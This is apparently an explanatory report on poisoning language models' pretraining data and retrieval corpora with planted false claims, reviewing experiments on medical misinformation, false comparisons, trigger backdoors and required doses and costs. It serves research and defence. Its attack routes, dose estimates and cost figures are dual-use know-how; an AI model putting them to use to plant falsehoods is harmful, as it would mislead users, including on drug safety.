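# Poisoning of pretraining and retrieval data with targeted misinformation

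## How a planted falsehood reaches a model's answer

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering text so that a language model that trains on it or reads it behaves as the attacker wants. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on one. This report covers a narrow form of poisoning, in which someone writes a specific false statement, called a planted claim, and puts it where a model will pick it up, so that the model later gives it to users as fact. Companies may do this to get chatbots to recommend their products, and others may do it to shift public opinion (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*).

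A planted claim can reach a model's answer through training or retrieval, and a single web page can be a source for both. The claim may be in the text a developer trains the model on, or in a collection of documents that the finished model searches before it answers.

Suppose there is an obscure herbal remedy called velmoss that strengthens the effect of blood thinners. People who take the two together risk serious bleeding. A seller of velmoss wants customers to think the combination is safe, so it publishes a batch of articles saying that it is.

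### The training route

Crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find, pick up some of the seller's articles. Many of these pages end up in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that training sets draw heavily on. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open training dataset, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026).

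Raw web pages are mostly unusable, so developers filter them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, describe the usual sequence, in which software extracts the main text of each page, identifies its language, applies simple quality rules and removes near-duplicates. Some developers add a trained classifier that scores quality. None of these steps checks whether velmoss is safe. Developers are relying on a document's surface quality to reflect its content, but a fluent false article looks much like a fluent true one.

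The developer then begins pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The developer cuts the surviving text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs the model over trillions of them. At each position the model predicts the next token, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Training on one of the seller's articles makes "safe" slightly more probable after a phrase about velmoss and blood thinners, while training on a pharmacist's warning does the same for "dangerous". The weights hold the combined result of these adjustments, without a record of which page caused each one.

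A pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better one, using example conversations and ratings of better and worse answers. That material may well not mention velmoss, in which case it won't contradict the seller's claim. The claim might still fade during post-training, but this is hard to settle by reasoning alone. Researchers have to test it by training models on poisoned text, as a New York University team did with medical falsehoods.

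Finally, a user asks whether velmoss is safe with blood thinners. If the planted articles influenced the model more than the warnings did, it answers yes, paraphrasing the false claim without citing a source.

The claim can also enter later, during continued pretraining, when a developer gives an existing model more next-token training on new documents, for instance to add recent health information. Many experimenters use this method because it costs far less than training a model from scratch. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) planted their false statements this way in *Misinformation Without Triggers*.

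### The retrieval route

Training stops at some date, and no model holds everything in its weights. Many products therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model as context for its answer. The collection it fetches from, called the retrieval corpus, may be a company's internal files, a medical library or the open web.

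A common design works as *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defending such systems, describes it. An encoder converts the question *q* into a list of numbers, and an encoder does the same for each document *d*. The system then computes a score

*s*(*q*, *d*) = sim(*f*<sub>Q</sub>(*q*), *f*<sub>D</sub>(*d*)),

where *f*<sub>Q</sub> and *f*<sub>D</sub> are the two encoders and "sim" measures how close their outputs lie. The *k* documents with the highest scores go to the model together with the question. The score measures relevance. An article titled "Is velmoss safe with blood thinners?" is extremely relevant to that question, whatever answer it gives.

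The seller publishes a page, and a search index adds it. When a user asks a related question, the system fetches the page and the model paraphrases it, perhaps with a link. No training takes place, so the model's weights don't change.

The seller succeeds only if the system retrieves the planted document and the model adopts its claim, and *ToxicRAG* (2026) includes both conditions in its definition of a successful attack. If the system gives the model five documents and the seller's article ranks sixth, the article has no effect. If it ranks first but the other four carry warnings, the model may still answer correctly. A single overall success figure combines both conditions, so a low figure could mean that the model was careful or only that the page never ranked high enough to be retrieved.

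### What the attacker controls, and what follows

Each experiment assumes what an attacker can do, and its results hold only under that assumption. For attacks through training data, these assumptions differ a good deal. Zhang, Rando and colleagues let the attacker insert documents of any content into the pretraining data, up to a fixed limit. The attacker does not choose where in the training order the documents land, does not know the model's design and has no hand in post-training. Graf and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who uses the web like anyone else, cannot tell which pages a crawler will save, and never touches the developer's code, data or weights, but may run filtering tools that developers have released publicly. Website owners, crawl operators and model developers control the stages between publication and training, so the attacker's influence is indirect and probabilistic.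 Zhang, Rando and colleagues therefore measure the effect of false text already in the corpus, while Graf and colleagues study how likely it is to get there.

*RAGSentinel* (2026) describes a retrieval attacker who can only add documents, and cannot alter the user's question, the retriever, the model or any defence that runs after retrieval. The attacker knows the target question, the family of retrieval model and the subject area of the database. The velmoss seller can easily guess the question but would probably know little about how a commercial search engine ranks results. Some corpora are also much harder to add documents to than others. Anyone can publish on the open web, while a hospital's private document store would require an account, an insider or a staff member who imports the wrong file.

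The two routes differ most visibly in speed. A page can influence retrieved answers as soon as an index includes it. The training route takes longer because it requires a crawl, a new dataset, a training run and a product release. People still confuse the two. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), despite its name, describes a BBC reporter's test in which chatbots repeated an invented hot-dog-eating title less than 24 hours after he had posted it. A live web search explains such a short delay far better than retraining does.

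Poisoning training data gives an attacker wider reach than poisoning retrieval data. A false claim in a model's weights can surface for any user, in any conversation that touches the subject, even with web search switched off. It can also pass to other models built on the same base. A retrieved claim affects only answers to questions that bring up the document. But *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that planted content in a retrieval corpus can persist across queries and sessions. It also works on any model connected to the search, including one trained only on clean text.

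A planted falsehood is much easier to remove from a retrieval index than from a model's weights. An operator who finds the velmoss article can delete it from the index, and the next search will not return it, though copies elsewhere may remain. There is no comparable way to delete a falsehood from weights. Graf and colleagues warn that mitigation after pretraining may mean retraining from scratch. Less drastic fixes work only in part. When Tian and Rizoiu further trained poisoned models on text that omitted the false statements, the models kept giving the false answers. Training on the corresponding true statements restored the right answers, but in one of their set-ups the models still failed at decisions that depended on those facts.

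### Two ways to count planted text

Research papers usually give the amount of planted text as a poisoning rate: the planted share of the whole training corpus, counted in tokens.

poisoning rate = planted tokens ÷ all tokens in the corpus

Zhang, Rando and colleagues mostly use a poisoning rate of 0.1%. In a corpus of one trillion tokens, that is one billion planted tokens, far more than the velmoss seller will ever write.

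But most of a corpus has nothing to do with velmoss. The topic share is the planted share of only those passages that bear on the targeted question.

topic share = planted passages on the question ÷ all passages on the question

Suppose the seller gets 200 articles of 500 tokens each into a one-trillion-token corpus that also contains 200 honest passages about velmoss and blood thinners. The planted articles total 100,000 tokens, or one ten-millionth of the corpus, but they make up half of its passages on that topic. The table shows variations on this example, and all its figures are invented.

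| Case | Planted passages | Honest passages | Poisoning rate | Topic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velmoss, one-trillion-token corpus | 200 | 200 | 0.00001% | 50% |
| Velmoss, corpus ten times larger, no new text on the question | 200 | 200 | 0.000001% | 50% |
| Velmoss, after filters remove 160 planted articles | 40 | 200 | 0.000002% | 17% |
| Aspirin instead of velmoss | 200 | 2,000,000 | 0.00001% | 0.01% |

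The velmoss and aspirin campaigns have the same poisoning rate in a one-trillion-token corpus, but the seller's position in them is very different. Enlarging the corpus doesn't help if the added text doesn't cover the subject. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter behind the hot-dog test made a similar distinction for chatbots with web search. The reporter said that a vast number of sources agree on Plato's main ideas, while product recommendations and local news do not have that many sources in agreement. Graf and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also more easily saturate the web text of languages in which little text exists.

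Topic share, the fraction of passages on a topic that repeat the falsehood, does not by itself predict the model's answer. A model trained on an even split of true and false passages about an herb may not give the false answer half the time. Pharmacists' warnings might be longer or clearer than the false passages, and what the model learned about similar herbs might also affect its answer. Still, when a paper reports that a tiny percentage of the training data was enough, topic share is more informative than that percentage.

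For retrieval, corpus size matters even less, because the model receives only the *k* documents the system fetched. Three planted pages among five are a majority, whether the index holds a thousand pages or a billion. *RAGSentinel* assumes that planted documents make up fewer than half of the retrieved set. That assumption seems safe for a well-covered topic such as aspirin, but it is much less safe in a data void, a question on which so few reliable pages exist that a handful of planted ones dominate the results.

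### What a planted claim is not

Much of the poisoning literature concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that stay dormant until a particular string, called a trigger, appears in the prompt. Planted claims usually need no trigger. Of the four attacks that Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested, three used one. The fourth, which they call belief manipulation, did not, and it could affect anyone who asked about the targeted comparison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) treats backdoors as a subclass of data poisoning, but *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes the insertion of a trigger as poisoning in its simplest form, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that every attack has one.

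The number of documents that suffices for a backdoor cannot be assumed to suffice for a planted claim. An attacker typically picks a trigger string that hardly occurs anywhere else, so almost every passage containing it is planted and its topic share is close to 100%. A false statement about velmoss, by contrast, appears alongside honest warnings that contradict it. A backdoor can also be harder to detect, because a tester who does not know the trigger may never set it off, whereas a plain question about velmoss can expose the false claim if someone thinks to ask it.

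Indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in documents, is a separate problem from planting false claims. An injected instruction is a command to the model, such as an order to recommend one shop, while a planted claim is only a statement about the world. The OECD's summary of the attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, lists indirect prompt injection as its own category. Developers can in principle build a system that ignores commands in fetched documents, but the system still has to use the factual claims in them, because that is why it fetches them. Some research groups the two problems together. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, for example, includes prompt hijacking among its knowledge poisoning methods. Success rates for attacks that combine the two are weak evidence of how well false statements work alone.

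Some errors, commonly called hallucinations, have no false source behind them. A model that has seen nothing about velmoss may still produce a confident reply, pieced together from what it has learned about other herbs. That reply could match the one the seller wanted word for word, but the cause affects the remedy, since better training against guessing does nothing about a claim the model has learned from text. A false claim in training data can reach a model's answer in the same way whether or not its writer meant to target a model. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on misleading Facebook posts about Australian bushfires, and the models repeated the story, though the people who posted it had been writing for human readers.

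A third way to implant a false fact is to edit a model's weights directly, which requires access to the model but no documents. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false biomedical facts by editing about 1.1% of a model's weights. They distinguish this method from data poisoning.

The remaining questions for the evidence are how much planted text it takes, on each route, to change what a model tells its users, and why the usual checks miss the change. Those checks include benchmark tests of general knowledge and uncertainty scores such as semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to one question differ in meaning.

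## Experiments that train models from scratch on poisoned text

The most direct way to measure the effect of planted text is to train one model from scratch on a corpus that contains a known amount of it, and another without it. If everything else stays the same, a difference between the two models probably comes from the planted text. Training is expensive, so researchers do only a few training runs and use models and corpora far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. Studies also differ in what they plant. The smallest effective dose in the experiments below was 250 documents, in a study that planted no false claims.

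### Medical misinformation in The Pile

In a New York University experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in their own copies of The Pile, an open collection of text that many developers have trained on. The US health agency AHRQ describes the experiment as a simulated attack in its PSNet summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

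According to TechSpot, the team chose 20 topics to target in each of three fields (general medicine, neurosurgery and medications) and found more than 14 million references to them in The Pile. The team then had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, write false articles on these topics, and replaced real text with some of them. Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* that the team produced 150,000 articles in 24 hours.

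Press accounts disagree about how much text the team replaced in the first round. TechSpot says 0.5% or 1% of the relevant information in one field, while Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, a news report reposted on a blog, says 0.5% of the entire training dataset. The number of articles fits TechSpot's version much better. The team wrote 150,000 articles, which is close to 1% of 14 million references (140,000). Half a percent of a 100-billion-token corpus would be 500 million tokens, or about a million articles of the length the team used in its later vaccine experiment. So the team probably poisoned about 0.5% of the text on the topic and a much smaller share of the whole dataset.

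The team trained six models on the corrupted data, a number that would fit three fields at two doses each. Medical experts checked 5,400 passages from these models for misinformation, and the team compared the results with output from a single clean baseline model. The poisoned models produced more harmful content. Some denied that covid-19 vaccines or antidepressants work, and some claimed that metoprolol, a blood pressure drug, can treat asthma.

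The harm also spread to medical subjects that the planted articles had not covered, which is hard to explain if a model learns each planted claim separately. The models may have learned something more general from the articles, such as a tendency to make confident, unorthodox medical statements.

In a second round, the team narrowed the subject to vaccines and poisoned a smaller share of the training data. Tangermann quotes the paper's main result, that harmful content rose by 4.8 percent after the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, a poisoning rate of 0.001%. The replacement text consisted of 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each, which cost US$5 to generate.

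The six models in this experiment were the team's own and similar in architecture to the older GPT-3, according to the reposted news report. The researchers did not poison GPT-4, although the university hospital, NYU Langone, says they injected misinformation into popular models "such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2". The other accounts contradict that claim, and NYU Langone itself says in the same passage that the simulated attack was against The Pile. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write the false articles, and LLaMA 2, a model from Meta, comes up in a calculation of what a larger attack would cost.

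### How large the rise was

"A 4.8 percent increase" could mean a rise of 4.8 percentage points or a relative rise of 4.8%. If the clean model gave harmful answers 2% of the time, the first would bring the rate to 6.8% and the second to 2.1%. Knowing the clean model's rate would resolve the ambiguity, but neither the press reports nor the hospital's account includes it.

Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a second reposted report, says that over 7% of answers were harmful at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, and that over 10% contained wrong information at 0.01%. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study for the newsletter JournalFeed, gives a p-value of 0.038 for the rise of about 5%, meaning that if the poisoning had no effect, there would be a 3.8% chance of seeing a difference at least this large.

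The p-value makes it much more likely that the 4.8% rise is in percentage points than that it is relative. Suppose the 7% and the 4.8% describe the same model, which none of these accounts confirms. If the rise is in percentage points, the clean model's rate would be a little over 2%, and a standard test comparing two proportions would give a p-value of 0.038 with roughly 160 graded answers from each model. If the rise is relative, the rates would be 6.7% and 7.0%, and reaching the same p-value would take more than 50,000 graded answers from each model. By comparison, the medical experts in the first round read 5,400 passages. Even if the clean model's rate were 20%, a relative rise of 4.8% would require about 15,000 graded answers per model.

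The planted articles probably raised the harmful share of answers by about five percentage points. That is serious for a medical tool, but the large majority of answers were still harmless. Tangermann's description of a model that "falls apart" at this dose greatly overstates the effect.

It's also unclear what the experts counted. The accounts use "harmful", "incorrect" and "misinformation" almost interchangeably, though an answer can be wrong without endangering anyone. The accounts also leave out what scale the experts used, whether they knew which model had written a passage, and how often two of them agreed. The p-value is so close to the conventional cut-off of 0.05 that judging borderline answers slightly more generously could have changed whether the result was statistically significant.

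The comparison has two further weaknesses. First, it uses a single baseline model. Two models trained on identical data still differ somewhat, because training starts from random weights and shuffles the text. A p-value calculated over answers doesn't account for this variation, because all of a model's answers come from the same training run. Second, the press accounts describe no matched control, meaning a model trained in the same way on the same amount of text, but with 2,000 accurate vaccine articles, also written by GPT-3.5, in place of the planted ones. Without that control, some of the rise could come from the planted articles' style or from the loss of the text they replaced. I would be surprised if style explained claims that vaccines don't work, but it might explain part of the spread to other subjects.

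The vaccine dose looks larger when compared with other text about vaccines. The 14 million references in The Pile average about 233,000 for each of the 60 topics. If vaccines had about that many, the 2,000 planted articles would equal slightly under 1% of them. Many of those references must mention vaccines only in passing, without addressing whether they work, so the planted articles probably made up a larger share of the text on that question.

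The team tried to repair the poisoned models with prompt engineering, instruction tuning and retrieval-augmented generation, but none of these helped, according to the second reposted report. The poisoned models also matched clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, though a screen built on a database of medical facts caught most of the false output. Carew considers the use of a single training dataset a significant limitation. Model size is another, since a GPT-3-like model trained on 100 billion tokens may be more or less affected by a false claim than a current commercial model.

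### False comparisons that last through post-training

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, by Zhang and colleagues, used much more planted text and tested whether its effect lasted through post-training. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, an open dataset. They then post-trained each model into a chatbot.

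For the belief-manipulation attack, the researchers wrote 50 factual comparisons and 50 product comparisons. The planted answers in the factual set were always wrong, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest or that Europe is larger than Africa. In the product set, the researchers chose the favoured brand at random. They wrote 50 differently worded questions for each comparison, planted answers to 40 of them in the training data, and kept the other 10 to test whether the attack did more than make the model memorise the planted exchanges.

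The test doesn't look at what the chatbot writes. For each held-out question *x*, the researchers prepared two answers, *y*⁺ favouring the planted side and *y*⁻ favouring the other. They then calculated how probable the model considered each one. The attack succeeds if

*p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) > *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*).

Suppose a model gives the sentence "Mont Blanc is taller" a probability of 0.0002 and "Everest is taller" a probability of 0.0001. The poisoning counts as successful because the false sentence is more probable, although the model would reply with some other sentence 99.97% of the time. That reply might be a longer version of the same falsehood, a correct answer or an evasive one. The score is also the same whether the falsehood is slightly more probable than the truth or virtually certain. However, the test needs no human graders and works even on small models that write poorly.

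Even an unpoisoned model will favour the planted side of some comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues report the poisoned models' increase over that baseline. Poisoning consistently shifted both factual and product comparisons towards the planted side, and the shift persisted after post-training. The falsehood can also appear in generated text, though one example doesn't establish how often. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, a poisoned 7-billion-parameter chatbot answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave false areas for both states.

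Planted text for these false beliefs made up 0.1% of the corpus, or 100 million tokens. If one training run carried all 100 comparisons, each received about a million planted tokens, as many as Alber's team used for its entire vaccine attack. A question with a one-sentence answer is well under 100 tokens long, so each planted exchange must have appeared hundreds of times. An attacker on the open web would struggle to get that much repetition past deduplication software.

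The much smaller figure in the same paper's abstract, 0.001%, is for an attack in which a trigger makes the model produce gibberish, not for one that plants a false belief. Because training is so expensive, Zhang and colleagues tested lower doses only for the gibberish attack, their most potent one, which clearly survived post-training at 0.001%. They did not look for the smallest dose that shifts a factual comparison, so that dose could be just below 0.1% or far below it. The match with Alber's 0.001% is a coincidence, and neither figure supports the other.

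Whether the poisoning survived post-training also depended on the behaviour it taught. A trigger meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests had no consistent effect on safety after post-training, perhaps because safety training directly teaches models to refuse such requests. Post-training probably did not directly counter the false comparisons, though a commercial developer's far more extensive post-training could cover more of their subjects.

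Zhang and colleagues describe their work as an approximation of industrial training. They trained their models for only about 5% of the full training run of the design they copied. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, against 63% for the fully trained original. They found no clear relation between model size and the strength of most attacks, and suggest that the short training may be the reason. The experiment therefore gives little basis for predicting whether a model a hundred times larger would be easier or harder to mislead.

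### A fixed number of documents for gibberish

Both experiments above set the amount of poisoned text as a share of the corpus. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needs a fixed share must plant more documents as models grow. Alexandra Souly and colleagues challenged the assumption that attackers need a fixed share in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and kept the number the same as the model and the corpus grew.

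The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, and the two smaller sizes also trained on half and double that amount. The team trained three models for every combination of settings, 72 in total. The planted documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a score that is high for text that looks random. A rise of 50 meant the output was visibly degraded.

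With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no noticeable protection.

Zhang and colleagues' gibberish results fit this fairly well. Their attack clearly worked with a million planted tokens, and the next smaller amount they tested was 100,000. Souly's team puts the threshold at about 170,000 to 420,000 tokens, which falls between those two amounts. The two groups used different documents and measured at different stages of training, so the agreement is only rough.

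Souly and colleagues also tried a trigger that switches the model's output from English to German, which requires coherent text. To save money, they resumed training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. The same held when they fine-tuned a finished chatbot to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

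None of these tests planted a false claim. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues distinguish belief manipulation from gibberish, which they describe as a collapse of the model's output. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. They also report that their pretraining attacks did not persist through post-training, so the figure of 250 applies only to a model that ordinary users would not encounter.

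### Why a false fact may need more

A false fact has to compete with honest passages, while a trigger has almost no competition, and a simplified calculation shows how this affects the dose. Suppose that a corpus contains *F* planted passages and *H* honest ones on some question, and that the model gives each answer as often as the passages do. The probability of the false answer is then

*F* ÷ (*F* + *H*).

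For a trigger, *H* is close to zero, so the result is close to 1 however large the corpus becomes. The attacker needs only enough documents for the model to learn the pattern, and that number need not grow with the corpus. For a well-covered subject such as aspirin, a corpus 20 times larger contains roughly 20 times as many honest passages. The attacker must then plant 20 times as many false ones to keep the same probability, so the false passages must make up a fixed share of the corpus.

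For velmoss, the invented herbal remedy, *H* may not grow, so the seller could succeed with the same number of articles as before. Whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of documents may therefore depend on how much honest text on the question is added as the corpus grows. Real models don't simply match frequencies, and larger ones learn more from each example, which could lower the number an attacker needs. No experiment described here has tested this directly by planting the same false claim in corpora of increasing size.

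Gibberish is also an easier target because any random string counts as success, whereas a false fact requires the model to express one particular meaning in answer to questions worded in many ways. But a false fact may need only a small change to a sentence the model can already write, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from complexity and how much from competition.

Later work on triggers suggests that the figure of 250 documents doesn't carry over even to other triggered behaviours. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a more complicated behaviour in a 4-billion-parameter model. The behaviour appeared on about 20% of prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but on at most 1.4% with 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents. Each result comes from a single training run, and a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked.

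*SilentCall* (2026) supports the idea that poisoning takes a fixed number of examples, but its number is different. It used 161 fine-tuning runs to try to plant a hidden behaviour in a 4-billion-parameter model. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Success did not vary consistently with the share of poisoned data.

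Most follow-up studies that do plant false facts continue training an existing model rather than training one from scratch. In one, *Layer of Truth* (2025), models preferred the false answer 5–9% of the time when a tenth of the training material was false, and 27–33% of the time when half of it was. In a training run of fixed length, raising the share of false material also raises the number of false passages, so results like this can't separate the effects of the two.

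Share does matter for a different kind of harm, the general loss of quality when part of a corpus is corrupt. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models with and without corrupted text and compared their perplexity on clean text. Writing *ε* for the poisoning rate, they define the damage as

Δ(*ε*) = *P*<sub>poisoned</sub>(*ε*) ÷ *P*<sub>clean</sub> − 1,

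and find that it approximately follows Δ ≈ *Cε*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the data. They prove that in a smooth, well-behaved model *a* would normally be 2, so that doubling the poison would quadruple the damage. Their measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time.

For a given model size and stage of training, diluting the poison reduces this general damage. This is consistent with Souly's result, because Halder and colleagues used higher poisoning rates and measured the average quality of the model's predictions. A model can predict ordinary text well and still produce gibberish after one trigger, or give one false answer about a drug.

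### What the doses imply for a larger corpus

Alber's team extended its own result to a larger model. TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing under US$100. The calculation keeps the poisoning rate constant:

2,000,000,000,000 tokens × 0.001% = 20,000,000 planted tokens

20,000,000 tokens ÷ 500 tokens per article = 40,000 articles

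If the fixed count also applied to false claims, the same 2,000 articles would be enough for either corpus, at a poisoning rate of 0.00005% in the larger one. The table compares these assumptions, converting every dose into 500-token articles.

| Assumption | 100-billion-token corpus | Two-trillion-token corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Alber's vaccine dose, fixed share of 0.001% | 2,000 articles | 40,000 articles |
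| Alber's vaccine dose, fixed count | 2,000 articles | 2,000 articles |
| Zhang's dose for 100 comparisons, fixed share of 0.1% | 200,000 articles | 4,000,000 articles |
| Souly's gibberish dose, fixed count of 420,000 tokens | 840 articles | 840 articles |

Only the 100-billion-token figures for Alber and Zhang correspond to doses used to plant false claims. The two-trillion-token figures are all extrapolated. Souly's row concerns gibberish rather than false claims, and its two-trillion-token figure is valid only if a pattern seen in models of up to 13 billion parameters, trained on at most 260 billion tokens, continues at larger scale.

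The vaccine estimate changes twentyfold depending on whether it is based on share or count, but writing the articles costs little either way. At US$5 for 2,000, 40,000 articles cost about US$100. The first reposted report estimates that similar attacks on the largest models would cost under US$1,000. At the same price and poisoning rate, that amount would pay for enough articles to poison a corpus of up to 20 trillion tokens.

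These prices don't cover the harder step of getting the articles into the training data. All three teams added their planted text directly to the corpus. Graf and colleagues note that a small number of documents could be effective only if they survive the developer's filters, and an attacker may have to publish many more pages than end up in the training data.

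## Experiments that feed false documents to models already trained

Continued pretraining lets research groups that could not pay to train a model from scratch run poisoning experiments. Svetlana Churina and colleagues at the National University of Singapore needed only one graphics processor for *Layer of Truth*, which used models of up to 7 billion parameters. Tian and Rizoiu poisoned eight models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, and repeated each run five times alongside a matched control.

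Continued pretraining imitates poisoned pretraining imperfectly, mainly because the false text is recent and concentrated. In pretraining, an article about velmoss is one document among billions, and the model then trains on much more text, perhaps including pharmacists' warnings. In continued pretraining, the false text comes last, so no later training can weaken it. False statements also made up about 35% of the training tokens in some of Tian and Rizoiu's runs, 350 times the poisoning rate Zhang's team used for its false comparisons.

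Such concentrated training has side effects that a few scattered articles would probably not have. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on documents about a single false fact, and it began to bring up that fact in answers to distantly related questions. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced the problem. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained this way also became worse at telling real places and companies from invented ones. One of Tian and Rizoiu's control models, trained on true statements, answered every direct question correctly but repeated the same background passage in reply to all 768 prompts that asked it to make a decision. Without that control, the failure could easily have been mistaken for an effect of misinformation.

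The method can also understate the danger. A model that has finished pretraining already strongly prefers Paris as the capital of France, and the false text has to overturn that preference, whereas a model trained from scratch is trained on the true and false statements together. Poisoned continued pretraining is also a realistic threat, since developers use continued pretraining themselves.

### Varying the false share

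*Layer of Truth* pairs well-established facts with plausible wrong answers, such as the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal, or Marseille instead of Paris as the capital of France. The researchers wrote both versions in several styles, from news reports to forum posts. They then trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, only on passages about 52 such facts. The share of false passages was 10%, 50%, 90% or 100%.

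These percentages are topic shares because the corpus contains only passages about the 52 facts. An entire training run covered about 12 million tokens. Adding all of that text to a one-trillion-token corpus would give a poisoning rate of about 0.001%, even if every passage were false. The model would also train on all the other text about cheetahs and Paris in that corpus, which could counteract the false passages.

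When 90% or 100% of the passages were false, more than 55% of the models' replies gave the planted answer, rising to about 64% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's abstract gives the above-55% result for false shares of "50–100%", but its detailed results show only 27–33% for an even split. One likely reason is that the models had already seen a great deal of accurate text on these subjects during pretraining. False passages therefore made up far less than half of everything they had trained on.

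Training on a larger share of false passages moved replies from the right answer to the planted one, while the proportion of ambiguous replies stayed at roughly 25–35%. Even when every passage was false, more than a third of replies did not give the planted answer.

Like Zhang's team, the researchers also compared the probabilities of the two answers, and they tracked the difference during training:

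Δ = log *p*(true answer | question) − log *p*(planted answer | question).

Δ is positive when the true answer is more probable. Models tended to prefer the true answers for long stretches of training and then switch quite abruptly. When all the text was false, their preferences shifted visibly after about 1,000 training steps. *Layer of Truth* equates this with roughly 100,000 tokens, but its stated settings are 1,024 tokens per step, which makes the total about a million. That is at most 20,000 tokens for each of the 52 facts.

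Some of the abruptness may come from the scoring. If Δ falls steadily from 10 to 1, the model still counts as correct at every step, but a small further drop below zero counts as a failure. All 52 facts were receiving similar doses at the same time, so Δ could have crossed zero for many of them at about the same point.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which modifies the output of the one before. To find where in the model the change occurred, the researchers converted the state after each layer into a prediction, as though the model had stopped there. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the planted answers became more likely than the correct ones in about the last dozen layers whenever at least half the text was false. On the cheetah question, the correct answer remained more likely until around layer 28.

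The cheetah example is not typical. It suggests that the correct answer persists inside the model until the last layers, but averaged over all 52 questions, the middle layers showed almost no preference either way. A change in the last layers is also less surprising than it sounds, because any model's choice of next word becomes final there.

The team then tried to reverse the change by patching, which replaced a poisoned model's internal state at one layer, just before it answered, with the corresponding state from a clean version. This restored the preference for the true answer in at most 56.8% of cases. It worked best in layers near the output and helped less when the model strongly favoured the planted answer. Patching near the output is nearly the same as substituting the clean model's answer, so the result provides little evidence about where the false fact is stored. Patching is also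 of little use as a repair, since a developer who has a clean version can simply use that.

Early in training, the models gave fluent reasons when asked to explain their wrong answers. One explained that helium's atomic number is 4 because it has four protons. After more than 1,000 training steps, the false answers remained, but the explanations broke down into fragments and loops, and one model repeated "5 × 6 = 25" ten times. The flip rates above 55% therefore come from models that no company would release, because they had lost much of their ability to write. The early checkpoints, which gave false answers with coherent explanations, probably better reflect what a user might encounter.

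### From the answer to a decision

*Layer of Truth* mostly measures which of two answers a model prefers. Tian and Rizoiu built a game called Guess the Capital to measure what happens when something else depends on that answer.

If the planted claim is that Berlin is the capital of France, the game puts cards for Paris, Berlin and six other cities on a board. A simple program has to pick the capital of France using only the language model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each question names four of the eight cities and asks whether the capital is among them. The model doesn't see the board and isn't told that a choice depends on its answers.

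Each card has its own pattern of seven correct answers. If the model's answers are *b* and the pattern for card *a* is *w*(*a*), the program picks the card with the smallest

*d*(*b*, *w*(*a*)) = number of questions on which *b* and *w*(*a*) differ.

Any two patterns differ on exactly four of the seven questions. For Paris and Berlin, those four questions each name only one of the cities. The other three name both or neither, so they cannot separate the two. A single wrong answer does not change the program's choice. Berlin beats Paris only if at least three of the four separating answers point to Berlin, or two if the tie-break also favors it. The program's rule is fixed, so its choice changes only if the model's answers change.

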